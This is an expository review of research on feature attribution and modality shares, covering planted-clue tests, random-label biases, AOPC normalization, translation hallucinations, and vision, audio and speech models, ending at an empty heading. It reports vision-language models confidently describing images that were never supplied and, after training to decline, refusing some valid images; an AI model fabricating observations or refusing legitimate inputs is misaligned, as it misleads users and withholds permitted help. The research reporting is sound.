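Suppose a cancer centre prints a small timestamp on its X-rays and a general hospital does not. A network trained on images from both could learn to predict cancer from the timestamp, since more of the centre's patients have cancer. Developers hope a saliency map would reveal this, but with real data they don't know whether the network used the timestamp.

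In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) used photographs of pairs of similar bird species and gave each photograph one of two labels at random, so nothing in the original picture could predict its label. They then altered part of every picture with the positive label, for example by blurring it, shifting its colours or adding a watermark. This alteration was the only clue a network could use to do better than chance. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them were right more than 95% of the time on new pictures.

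In those networks, nearly all the credit should go to the region that the alteration could affect. Zhou and colleagues measured its share as

Σ_{i in region} |φᵢ| / Σ_i |φᵢ|

SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that averaged 40% of the picture. The other 31% went to pixels that could not have predicted the label. Random scores would have given the region about 40%. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients, GradCAM and LIME (which deletes random parts of an input and fits a linear model to the results) did worse, and no method was consistently close to 100%.

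The methods were also better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence had decided the answer. People most need help finding faint alterations, but no method was especially good at this, and SHAP was worse at finding faint watermarks than obvious ones. Rising accuracy during training must mean that the model is relying more on the clue, but only SHAP showed a consistent increase, and only with watermarks.

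For text, Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights in a recurrent network that classifies beer reviews. They again assigned the labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. In two harder versions, only the articles in one half of the review matched the label, while those in the other half were decoys. All the networks were more than 97% accurate.

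| Location of the clue | Clue's share of the words | Clue's share of attention | Attention on useless words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review, first run | 7.9% | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Whole review, 11 runs | 7.9% | 10.3% | 89.7% |
| First half, 11 runs | 4.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Second half, 11 runs | 3.8% | 12.0% | 88.0% |

When the clue was in the second half, the decoys received 12.6% of the attention, slightly more than the clue. The results varied widely between runs. With the clue in the first half, one network put almost all its attention on the right articles, but retraining did not reproduce this.

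These figures may slightly understate how well attention weights show what the network used. A recurrent network passes information along the sentence, so the vector for "beer" can already contain information about the article before it. If the network got the clue from that vector, a high weight on "beer" would correctly identify the vector it used but not the word that mattered.

Zhou and colleagues' measure is itself a normalized share, so it does not reflect the size of the scores. Their networks also depended heavily on the planted clue, so the tests do not cover a model that barely reacts to its input.

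### Networks built by hand

Even a perfectly accurate network may not use a clue as its designers intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that was right on all its training images but used only the objects near the edge and ignored those in the centre, though it was meant to use both. To avoid this problem, the researchers set the weights by hand.

Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours on a dark grey background and identifies which patch colour covers the most pixels. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Small groups of ReLU units detect exact colour values, and later layers count the matches. All patch pixels therefore matter equally, and the background does not matter. After the softmax, pixels of the winning colour count for the answer and pixels of the other patch colours count against it.

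A method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of credit on relevant pixels, with recall, the share of the relevant area that the map covers.

| Method and setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients or occlusion, black baseline | Fails |
| Integrated Gradients or occlusion, background colour as baseline | Passes |
| DeepSHAP, signs ignored | Passes |
| DeepSHAP, positive or negative scores alone | Fails |
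| LIME, segments from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fails |
| LIME, segments from Quickshift | Passes, but would fail at 0.6 |
| LIME, segments from SAM | Passes |
| GradCAM and two masking methods, positive pixels only | Passes |

Occlusion here means covering parts of the image with the baseline colour. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks. LIME scores whole segments of an image, so its result depends on which program divides the image. The standard for passing is low. A method with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.7 has an F1 score of 0.51, even though 60% of its credit is on irrelevant pixels.

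Part of the baseline's effect comes from the method's arithmetic. If the baseline is the background colour, Integrated Gradients gives every background pixel zero regardless of how the network works, as it did with the black pixels on MNIST. That result is correct here because the background is irrelevant, but the method would also give zero to a background that the network relied on. With photographs or text, the true baseline is unknown, and a bad choice isn't visible in the map.

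Zhang and colleagues describe their test as a way to rule methods out, since passing in one artificial network does not guarantee good results in others. They tested only image networks without attention layers.

### Sequences with nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested what attribution methods highlight when no token should stand out. They trained classifiers on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only commas and full stops, another mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, and a third arranged different punctuation marks in random order. For each dataset, they fine-tuned BERT (110 million parameters) and ModernBERT (149 million) ten times with different random seeds, on 8,000 sequences. The classifiers performed at chance level, as expected with random labels.

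Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods to 1,000 new sequences and recorded which token got the highest score in each. Without any bias, every position should win about equally often, and so should every symbol. They measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for a perfectly even distribution and at most 1. The results for commas and full stops were:

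| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Symbol, BERT | Symbol, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

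On ModernBERT, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the first token. Integrated Gradients selected tokens more evenly across positions but was biased towards full stops over commas. A user who saw only one of these maps might conclude that the model relied on the start of the text or the ends of sentences.

The preferences also changed with the data. On the sequences of varied punctuation marks, the plain gradient's position bias for ModernBERT was 0.05, while its symbol bias was 0.56, the highest in the study. Kamp and colleagues attribute such biases to the method, the model and the random seed together. The methods disagreed about the same classifiers, so the biases cannot come from the classifiers alone. In most comparisons, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased.

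Part of the bias could still accurately describe the classifier. A network that has failed to learn random labels may still be more sensitive to its first token than to others, and a gradient would correctly reflect that. Chance-level accuracy shows that the network's output is unrelated to the labels, but the output may still depend on the input.

Recording only the top token discards more information about magnitude than dividing by the sum does. Even a sequence whose scores are all tiny has a top token, unless there is a tie. So Kamp and colleagues also measured raw effects on the varied punctuation marks. For all six methods and both models, removing the top token changed the probability of the correct label by 0.01 or less on average. Keeping only the top token changed it by at most 0.07.

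These measures could not distinguish more biased methods from less biased ones, but Kamp and colleagues suggest using them to check the model, since they correctly show that it had found no useful signal. They are weaker evidence that the output hardly changed. Because the labels are random, each change in the output is as likely to favour the correct label as to count against it, so the average can be near zero even if every change is large. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this.

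Kamp and colleagues added a test with a real signal, in which classifiers learned to recognize statements about causes. The positive texts presented each set of three causal sentences in every possible order, so no position was more informative than another. BERT and ModernBERT both scored above 0.98, and the position biases were mostly smaller. The explanations for BERT still gave more weight to the last sentence, especially for texts without causal statements.

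### Traps in grading explanations

Nobody knows the right attribution scores for an ordinary model, so researchers often evaluate scores by comparing them with human judgment or by deleting parts of the input. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains how each approach can go wrong.

Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short documents, and it answered 65.7% of them correctly. When they replaced the questions with empty text, the trained model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. This test, which needed no attribution scores, showed that many of the model's answers depended little on the question. An attribution map that highlighted the question would be misleading for those answers, even though it would look sensible to a human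 judge, because a person needs to read the question to answer it.

Deletion tests, like those that compared LRP with leave-one-out, avoid human judgment by removing the highest-scoring parts and measuring how far the output falls. But this is itself a kind of ablation, so the test may simply reward methods that resemble it. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a BERT model that classifies film reviews, and altered the sentences in three ways. In this table, a higher number is better:

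| How the test alters words | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces them with likely alternatives | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replaces unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Leave-one-out computes its scores by deleting words, Marg by averaging over likely replacements, and HEDGE by padding the rest of the sentence. Each method scored best when the test altered the input in the same way as the method.

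Even a reliable attribution method can give different scores when someone rewords a sentence without changing the model's answer, because the model may have reached that answer by a different route. Ju and colleagues built a classifier that first selects some of the words and then uses only those, so they knew which words it used. They searched for rewordings that kept the answer but changed the selection. When they changed 10% of the words, they found versions with no selected word in common with the original for 31.8% of the film reviews. When they changed 20%, they found such versions for 50.5% of the reviews.

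Altered inputs can also be unlike anything the model saw in training. Zhang and colleagues could measure how much this matters in their hand-built networks, because they knew the correct ranking of the attribution methods. In one version, unfamiliar colours made the network behave unpredictably. The correlation with the correct ranking was then only 0.02 for a test that gradually inserted pixels and 0.47 for a deletion test. When unfamiliar colours had no effect, the correlations rose to 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion.

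### A normalization that adds information

A widely used deletion test is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For an input with N parts, it removes them one after another, starting with the highest score, and averages the drop in the output:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ (f(x) − f(x without the first i parts))

A higher AOPC is better. The test uses only the order of the attribution scores, not their size. But the AOPC is in the units of the model's output, so it depends on the model as well as on the explanation.

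Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models of four features, each equal to 1:

- f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and the correct attribution scores are the coefficients. Removing the features from the highest score down lowers f₁ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The explanation of f₂ gets the better grade, although both explanations are perfect, because f₂ relies mainly on fewer features.

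Interactions between features also affect the highest possible AOPC. Edin and colleagues compared a model that needs only one feature of each pair with a model that needs both. The highest possible AOPC was 0.6 for the first and 0.925 for the second.

The same happens with trained language models. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest AOPC that any order of deletion could achieve was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews, and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues correct for this with

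normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

where the limits are the lowest and highest AOPC of any order for that model and input. If the lower limit were zero in both cases, 0.25 would become 0.83 for the RoBERTa model and 0.31 for the BERT model.

Finding the exact limits means searching all possible orders, and a 12-word text has about 479 million. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. This took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT on a data-centre GPU. Keeping five orders was enough for most datasets, but one collection of news articles needed 1,000.

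Edin and colleagues applied the correction to twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. Within one model, the ranking of the methods hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 between the raw and normalized results. The ranking of the models often changed much more, with correlations from 0.25 to 1.0. They identified eleven earlier studies that had compared raw AOPC between models. Some of these studies used the comparison to argue that a new training method made models easier to explain. Those conclusions may not hold after normalization.

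This normalization helps because its limits come from new measurements. The search runs the model on many altered inputs to find how far its output could have fallen, which gives readers a scale for interpreting 0.25. Dividing attribution scores by their sum involves no new measurement and discards the total.

The normalized AOPC is a grade for the explanation, though, and not a measure of the model's reliance on its input. Take the two prompt classifiers from the worked example, whose three tokens raised the log-odds of "harmful" by 0.02 in Model A and by 5 in Model B. If the effects are additive, deleting the tokens from the highest score down gives these values in log-odds:

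| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC | 0.017 | 4.17 |
| Lower limit | 0.010 | 2.50 |
| Upper limit | 0.017 | 4.17 |
| Normalized AOPC | 1 | 1 |

Both explanations rank the tokens correctly and deserve full marks. But the normalized AOPC no longer shows that Model A barely reacts to its prompt, though the upper limit still does. If a model ignored its prompt completely, both limits would be zero, and the normalized AOPC would be zero divided by zero or a ratio of rounding errors. Anyone who publishes the normalized AOPC should therefore also report the two limits, which takes no extra computation because the search has already found them.

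## Shares between two inputs: translation, images and sound

A saliency map over one document always has a darkest word, even if the model ignored the whole document. This should be less of a problem when the scores are normalized over both the document and what the model might have used instead. A translation model, for example, chooses each word using the original sentence and the words it has already written. If the scores of both inputs sum to one and the model stops using the original sentence, that sentence's share should fall, which would reveal that the model is ignoring it.

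Even this denominator leaves out the base value, so it excludes any answer the model would have given anyway. If the two inputs together barely change the output, one of them can still have a 60% share. At best, the shares show which input mattered more.

### The source's share of a translation

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used LRP to divide the credit for each translated token between the source (the original sentence) and the prefix (the translation so far):

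R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

Here t is the token's position in the translation. LRP's total is the logit of the chosen token, and Voita and colleagues set this total to 1 for every token, so a token with a logit of 2 and a token with a logit of 12 have the same total. The first token has no prefix, so the source gets a share of 1, even if the model begins every translation with the same word.

Voita and colleagues trained an English–French model on a million sentence pairs and measured the shares on 1,000 pairs of equal length. The source's share fell as the translation grew, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence marker. They then replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share dropped sharply at every position, even when the false prefix was only one token long. They took this as a sign that the model had begun to hallucinate, which in translation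 means writing fluent text unrelated to the source.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result with a different method, ALTI+, in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. ALTI+ estimates how much each token's vector contributes to each vector in the next layer, scales these contributions to sum to one, and multiplies them through the network. They inserted a marker for an unknown word into the prefix of a German–English model to cause hallucinations. They counted a hallucination when the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was at least 20 without the marker and at most 3 with it. The source's share was much lower in these hallucinations than in the undisturbed translations.

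ALTI+ leaves out the model's last step, which turns the final vector into word probabilities. Its shares therefore describe how the vectors mix, and a low source share does not show how much the source changed the probability of any particular word.

In both experiments, the researchers caused the problem by giving the model a faulty prefix. A model given the start of an unrelated sentence is likely to continue it, so a large share for the prefix is unsurprising. Hallucinations in normal use can begin without such a prefix.

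### Hallucinations with a higher source share

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, altered the source and left the prefix unchanged. They took 50,000 sentence pairs from the training data of an English–Chinese model and deleted random letters, capitalized random words, or inserted a random token at the start. If the model's earlier translation was reasonably good, they counted the new one as a hallucination when it had almost no overlap with the earlier one and was not just a copy of the source. This gave 623 pairs of good and hallucinated translations for misspellings, 270 for capitals and 1,307 for inserted tokens.

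In one pair, the source says that American Republicans living abroad are not holding an election or sending delegates to the convention. The model translated it well. When a few letters were missing from the source, the model instead wrote in Chinese that administrators may keep or delete any content in the comments they manage.

The source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1, whereas it should have been lower if hallucinating models neglect the source. Xu and colleagues concluded that the low-share hypothesis does not hold for hallucinations that the model generates itself. They also tested an older suspicion that hallucinating models concentrate on the source's end token, which carries little information. That token had 10.8% of the source's contribution in the hallucinations and 11.2% in the good translations.

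The clearest sign of a hallucination was that the pattern of source scores hardly changed from one output token to the next. In a good translation, the highest scores move around the source as the model translates each part. In a hallucination, the same few source tokens, mostly near the beginning, kept the highest scores almost throughout. Xu and colleagues measured this by averaging the source scores over short stretches of the output and computing the cosine similarity between neighbouring stretches. The similarity was 3.16 standard deviations higher for hallucinations with repetitive loops than for their non-hallucinated counterparts, and 2.16 higher for more fluent hallucinations. With attention weights in place of LRP scores, the difference was 1.92 for the repetitive hallucinations but −1.10 for the fluent ones, meaning that the fluent hallucinations had lower similarity than their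 counterparts.

A source sentence can receive a large share of the attribution for a translation unrelated to its meaning, because the translation may still depend on the source. In the example, deleting a few letters replaced the whole translation, so the model was sensitive to its source. A model that wrote the same sentence about administrators whenever a source began with an unfamiliar token would also depend on the source, while ignoring nearly all of its content.

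The source's share can also rise because the prefix contributes less. Suppose the source and the prefix each have 3 units of relevance in a good translation, while in a hallucination the source has 2.4 and the prefix 1.6. The source's relevance has fallen by a fifth, but its share has risen from 50% to 60%. Because the analysis sets every total to 1, readers can't distinguish this from a case in which the source's relevance grew.

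LRP may have added to the effect, because both Voita and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used a version that counts only positive contributions at each neuron. If words in the source make the hallucinated token less likely, much of that evidence is left out of the source's score instead of lowering it. Voita and colleagues had also tried counting negative contributions, but rejected the resulting maps after looking at them.

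In all three studies, the input that the researchers corrupted gained share. Voita and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues corrupted the prefix, while Xu and colleagues corrupted the source. The share may therefore have partly reflected which input contained the unusual text. The studies used different models and languages, so this is only a possible explanation.

Xu and colleagues compared the source's share only for hallucinations caused by altered sources, in one language pair. A low source share might still be a useful warning sign of hallucinations from unaltered sources.

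Xu and colleagues did test the changing pattern of scores on hallucinations from unaltered sources. People who knew both languages labelled 300 of 831 translations as hallucinations. The researchers then trained a detector with fewer than 400 parameters on two kinds of feature: how similar the source scores stayed during the translation, and how the scores were distributed over the first and last source tokens. Given a random hallucination and a random other translation, the detector ranked the hallucination as more suspicious 91% of the time for German–English and 96% for English–Chinese. Removing the similarity features lowered these figures to 77% and 80%, while removing the distribution features hardly changed them.

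Neither kind of feature includes the size of the scores or the source's share of the total, because the distribution over source tokens is normalized by the source's own sum and cosine similarity ignores length. Normalized scores can therefore help detect bad translations, even though the source's total share was misleading in the experiment with altered sources. The detector was less reliable where hallucinations were rare. Among the 20 most suspicious translations of 10,000 news sentences, 45% were hallucinations.

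### Dividing an answer between an image and a question

Models that accept images or sound raise the same question as translation models. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended their earlier measure, MM-SHAP, to models that write answers one token at a time. It computes a Shapley value φⱼ for every text token and image patch, takes absolute values, and calculates

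text share = Σ_text |φⱼ| / (Σ_text |φⱼ| + Σ_image |φⱼ|)

On VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, four models had text shares between 85% and 97%, with the rest going to the image. A model needs the question to know what to answer, so text can have a large share even when the image decides the answer. These shares are therefore not strong evidence that the models neglected the images.

One question in the paper is "What color is the street paint in the image?", and the answer is yellow. Suppose the log-odds of "yellow" are −5 with neither input, −5 with the image alone, −1 with the question alone and 3 with both. If each input counts as one part, the image's Shapley value is the average of its effect without the question (0) and with it (4), which is 2. By the same calculation, the question scores 6, or 75% of the total. Yet removing the image lowers the probability of "yellow" from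 0.95 to 0.27.

However, if the model ignored the image completely but used the question, the image's share would be exactly zero. This is an advantage over normalizing scores within a single image, where some patch always gets the highest score. Shares between zero and one are harder to interpret.

For longer answers, Parcalabescu and Frank divide the scores for each output token by the sum of their absolute values, then average over the tokens. They do this because the magnitudes vary with the output probabilities and base values. The division also gives a token that the inputs hardly affected as much weight as one that they decided. Suppose a model answers "The paint is yellow" and only two tokens matter for the comparison:

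| Output token | Image's score | Text's score | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.009 | 0.001 | 90% |
| "yellow" | 0.100 | 0.900 | 10% |
| Average of the shares | | | 50% |
| Share of the summed scores | 0.109 | 0.901 | 11% |

Other researchers add up the scores before dividing, so a share from one study may not be comparable with a share from another.

Parcalabescu and Frank found that image shares were higher when models explained their answers than when they gave them, with text shares falling by 1 to 30 percentage points. They asked why models would rely little on the image to answer and then rely on it more to explain. One possible reason is that an explanation mentions more visible details, each of which needs the image. The comparison shows that a model's image share can differ for the same picture and question, depending on whether the model is answering or explaining.

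### Music and the number of pieces

Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, applied MM-SHAP to two models that answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. They tested each model with and without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Audio's share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio, with example | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-Audio, without example | 0.47 | 0.21 |
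| MU-LLaMA, with example | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| MU-LLaMA, without example | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The better model had the lower audio share. Within each model, the share did not differ consistently between correct and incorrect answers. A balanced share is therefore not evidence that a model understood the music.

Qwen-Audio's low audio share also did not mean that it ignored the sound. When asked which sound effect a piece contained, it answered that it was a bell, and the positive audio scores for the token "bell" were often high where the bell rang. Morais and Fuentes found similar cases among 13 questions about individual sounds. When they asked Qwen-Audio to describe recordings instead of choosing an answer, the audio's share rose to about 0.73.

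Because these shares use absolute values, they can depend on how finely the researchers divide the input. Suppose a recording raises an output by 1, and the text has absolute scores that sum to 5. If the researchers score the recording as one piece, its share is 1/6, or 17%. If they split it into halves that score 3 and −2, the scores still add up to 1, but their absolute values sum to 5, so the share becomes 50%. MU-LLaMA had negative audio scores about as strong as its positive ones, and Morais and Fuentes note that this affects its final share.

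To balance the comparison, Morais and Fuentes cut each recording into as many pieces as the text has tokens. With 100 tokens, a ten-second clip has pieces of about a tenth of a second. A longer question makes the pieces shorter, so the audio's share depends on the wording of the question. Morais and Fuentes warn that some pieces may be too short to contain anything meaningful to a listener.

### Speech with and without the speaker's lips

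Speech recognition allows a clearer comparison between shares and removal, because researchers can remove either the sound or the video of the speaker's lips. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) did both with six models. In clean conditions, removing the video barely changed the word error rate, while removing the sound multiplied it by ten to a hundred for most models.

The models could transcribe clean recordings almost as well without the video. For most of them, the video still received 27% to 37% of the Shapley scores, and the sound received the remaining 63% to 73%.

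Both results can be correct, because a Shapley value includes what an input would contribute if others were missing. Suppose the log-odds of the correct word are −10 with neither input, 3 with sound alone, −2 with video alone and 3 with both. Video adds 8 when there is no sound and nothing when there is, so its Shapley value is 4. The sound scores 9. Compare this with the question about street paint:

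| | Street paint | Clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| Visual input | Photograph | Lip video |
| Other input | Question | Sound |
| Log-odds with both inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Log-odds without the visual input | −1 | 3 |
| Visual input's share | 25% | 31% |

The photograph determines the answer despite having the smaller share, while the lip video has the larger share but makes no difference as long as the sound is present. To find out whether an input mattered in this case, a reader needs the second-to-last row, because the share doesn't include that information.

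Cappellazzo and colleagues also added background chatter ten times as powerful as the speech (−10 decibels). For most models, the sound's share fell to between 38% and 46%. They conclude that the models shift towards the video but remain biased towards the sound. One model, Auto-AVSR, stayed near 57% at all noise levels, probably because it combines the two inputs with fixed weights.

The sound's share can fall without the video's influence growing. If the sound's total score dropped from 7 to 2.2 while the video's stayed at 3, the sound's share would fall from 70% to 42%, even though the model used the video as much as before. Publishing the total scores next to the shares would distinguish this from a real shift towards the video.

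The shares were also a poor guide to which transcriptions were wrong. With the loudest chatter, the sound's share for the model Omni-AVSR was 45% to 46% whether it made few errors or many. For Whisper-Flamingo, it varied between 38% and 45% without a consistent trend. Noise level affected the shares much more than the difficulty of the recording did.

### Video shares and lost accuracy

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, compared shares with accuracy for six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They divided the Shapley scores among three inputs: the video, the question and the list of possible answers. Separately, they blanked out each input and measured the change in accuracy. They also calculated a share per feature, which divides each input's total by its number of frames or words before comparing the inputs. Their subsets of EgoSchema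 and HD-EPIC, two datasets filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, gave results such as these:

| Model and dataset | Video's total share | Video's share per feature | Accuracy | Change without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video, EgoSchema | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.72 | −0.26 |
| VideoLLaMA3, EgoSchema | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.70 | −0.26 |
| FrozenBiLM, EgoSchema | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-Video, HD-EPIC | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
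| InternVideo, HD-EPIC | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

The video's share was twice as large for VideoLLaMA3 as for LLaVA-Video on EgoSchema, but both models lost 26 percentage points of accuracy, or 13 questions out of 50, without the video. InternVideo had a higher share than either and did slightly better on HD-EPIC without the video. Each dataset had only 50 or 60 questions, so that improvement was about four questions and could be chance.

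Dividing each share by the number of features reverses one of the rankings. FrozenBiLM received 10 frames and VideoLLaMA3 received 180. The video's total share was larger in VideoLLaMA3, but its share per feature was larger in FrozenBiLM, whose accuracy did not change without the video. Both measures are valid, since the total describes the whole video and the share per feature describes a typical frame, but papers need to specify which one they report.

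The number of possible answers also affected the results. When Pollard and Wray added more wrong answers, the per-feature shares of the video and the question rose. With ten extra answers, removing the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema by 40 points instead of 26. The model had not changed, so both the share and the loss depend partly on the test.

### Taking the image away

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (March 2026) ran a no-input control on leading models from late 2025, asking 200 questions about images without supplying any. All the models described details of the missing images without expressing doubt, on average more than 60% of the time. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray that did not exist, GPT-5 reported that the lungs were clear. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

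They then removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and defined a model's mirage score as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averaged over the models, the share kept ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical ones at the upper end. This score is also a ratio, but both accuracies come from new runs of the model, and reporting them separately would show the size of the difference.

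Asadi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The small model had the advantage of learning the benchmark's patterns. Its success shows that the wording of the questions and answers contains enough clues for a high score, so a high score on ReXVQA is weak evidence that a model used the X-rays.

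The wording of the control also affects performance. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse in most categories than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that the model relies more on hidden clues when it behaves as though an image were present. An analyst who tells the model that the image is missing could therefore underestimate how well it does without images.

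### Lucky guesses

The mirage score counts lucky guesses as retained accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing gets 50% right. A model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%, even if all its accuracy above chance came from the images. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes-or-no questions in this test.

For two of the others, Asadi and colleagues published the number of questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly without images. Subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing gives a stricter ratio:

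| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Guessing | Mirage score | After subtracting guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 63% | 45% |

The corrected ratios are lower but still high. GPT-5.1 did much better than chance without images, so luck cannot explain the whole effect.

Luck has more influence on B-Clean, a procedure that Asadi and colleagues propose for cleaning benchmarks. It removes every question that at least one of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. If the three models had guessed independently at random, it would have removed about 49% of questions with five options and 58% of those with four.

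After the cleaning removed questions from MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The score may be this low because the procedure keeps questions that the models got wrong from the text alone, including those whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

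In October 2026, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, checked the same rule against guessing. They gave five models 4,751 questions from ten domains, with and without images:

| Type of question | At least one model correct without the image | Expected from five random guessers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes or no | 86.2% | 96.9% |
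| Other open-ended | 17.5% | No chance level |

The models did worse than the random guessers partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the counts for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions provide little evidence. The 17.5% for open-ended questions is better evidence, because random guesses would almost never match the expected answer.

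They also calculated the accuracy gained from the image, which keeps the size of the effect:

| Domain | With images | Without images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.773 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
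| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.012 |

The gain of 0.773 shows that the models used the images of documents. The small gains are harder to interpret, because a gain near zero can come from the way researchers run the test. On MMMU-Pro, the models scored only 0.10 with images, which is worse than guessing. Ahmed and colleagues limited most answers to 128 tokens, which cut off the longer ones. GPT-5.5 also returned so many empty answers that few of its results could count towards the gains. In the earlier study by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gained about 22 points from the images on MedXpertQA-MM and 28 on MMMU-Pro.

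### Does success without an image mean that the model ignores images?

A model that does well without images may still use them when it has them. Suppose it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with the images and 70 without them. Its mirage score is 100%, but the images could have turned 30 wrong answers into right ones and 30 right answers into wrong ones. Images can also make a model much more confident in its answers without changing them. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

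There is a theoretical reason to expect some neglect. Ahmed and colleagues prove that under the usual training objective, the best model that ignores images does worse than the best model overall by exactly

I(A; V | Q)

This is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the image always settles which is right. If the text gives no clue, ignoring the image raises the loss by 0.69 nats per question. If the text already makes one answer 90% likely, the increase falls to 0.33 nats. With even stronger clues in the text, training hardly penalizes a model for ignoring the image. The theorem shows that such a model can do nearly as well in training as one that uses the image, but not that training produces such a model.

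Researchers can test whether a model uses a particular image by keeping the question the same and changing the image. Ahmed and colleagues define a measure for this, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities for one image and for another. It is zero only if the probabilities do not depend on the image, and it grows as the probabilities differ more.

Their experiments used a coarser test, showing each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. A language model judged the responses, counting each as a mirage unless it mentioned the problem or, for an unrelated image, described what was there. Before any extra training, ten base models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images. This shows that the models often failed to notice a bad image, but an image they didn't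 mention could still have changed the answer.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained the models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. The mirage rate fell to between 3% and 18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images from the same domain, such as another patient's X-ray. The models also began to decline some valid images, between 3.5% and 25% of them across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

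## Language models that answer from memory rather than from the prompt

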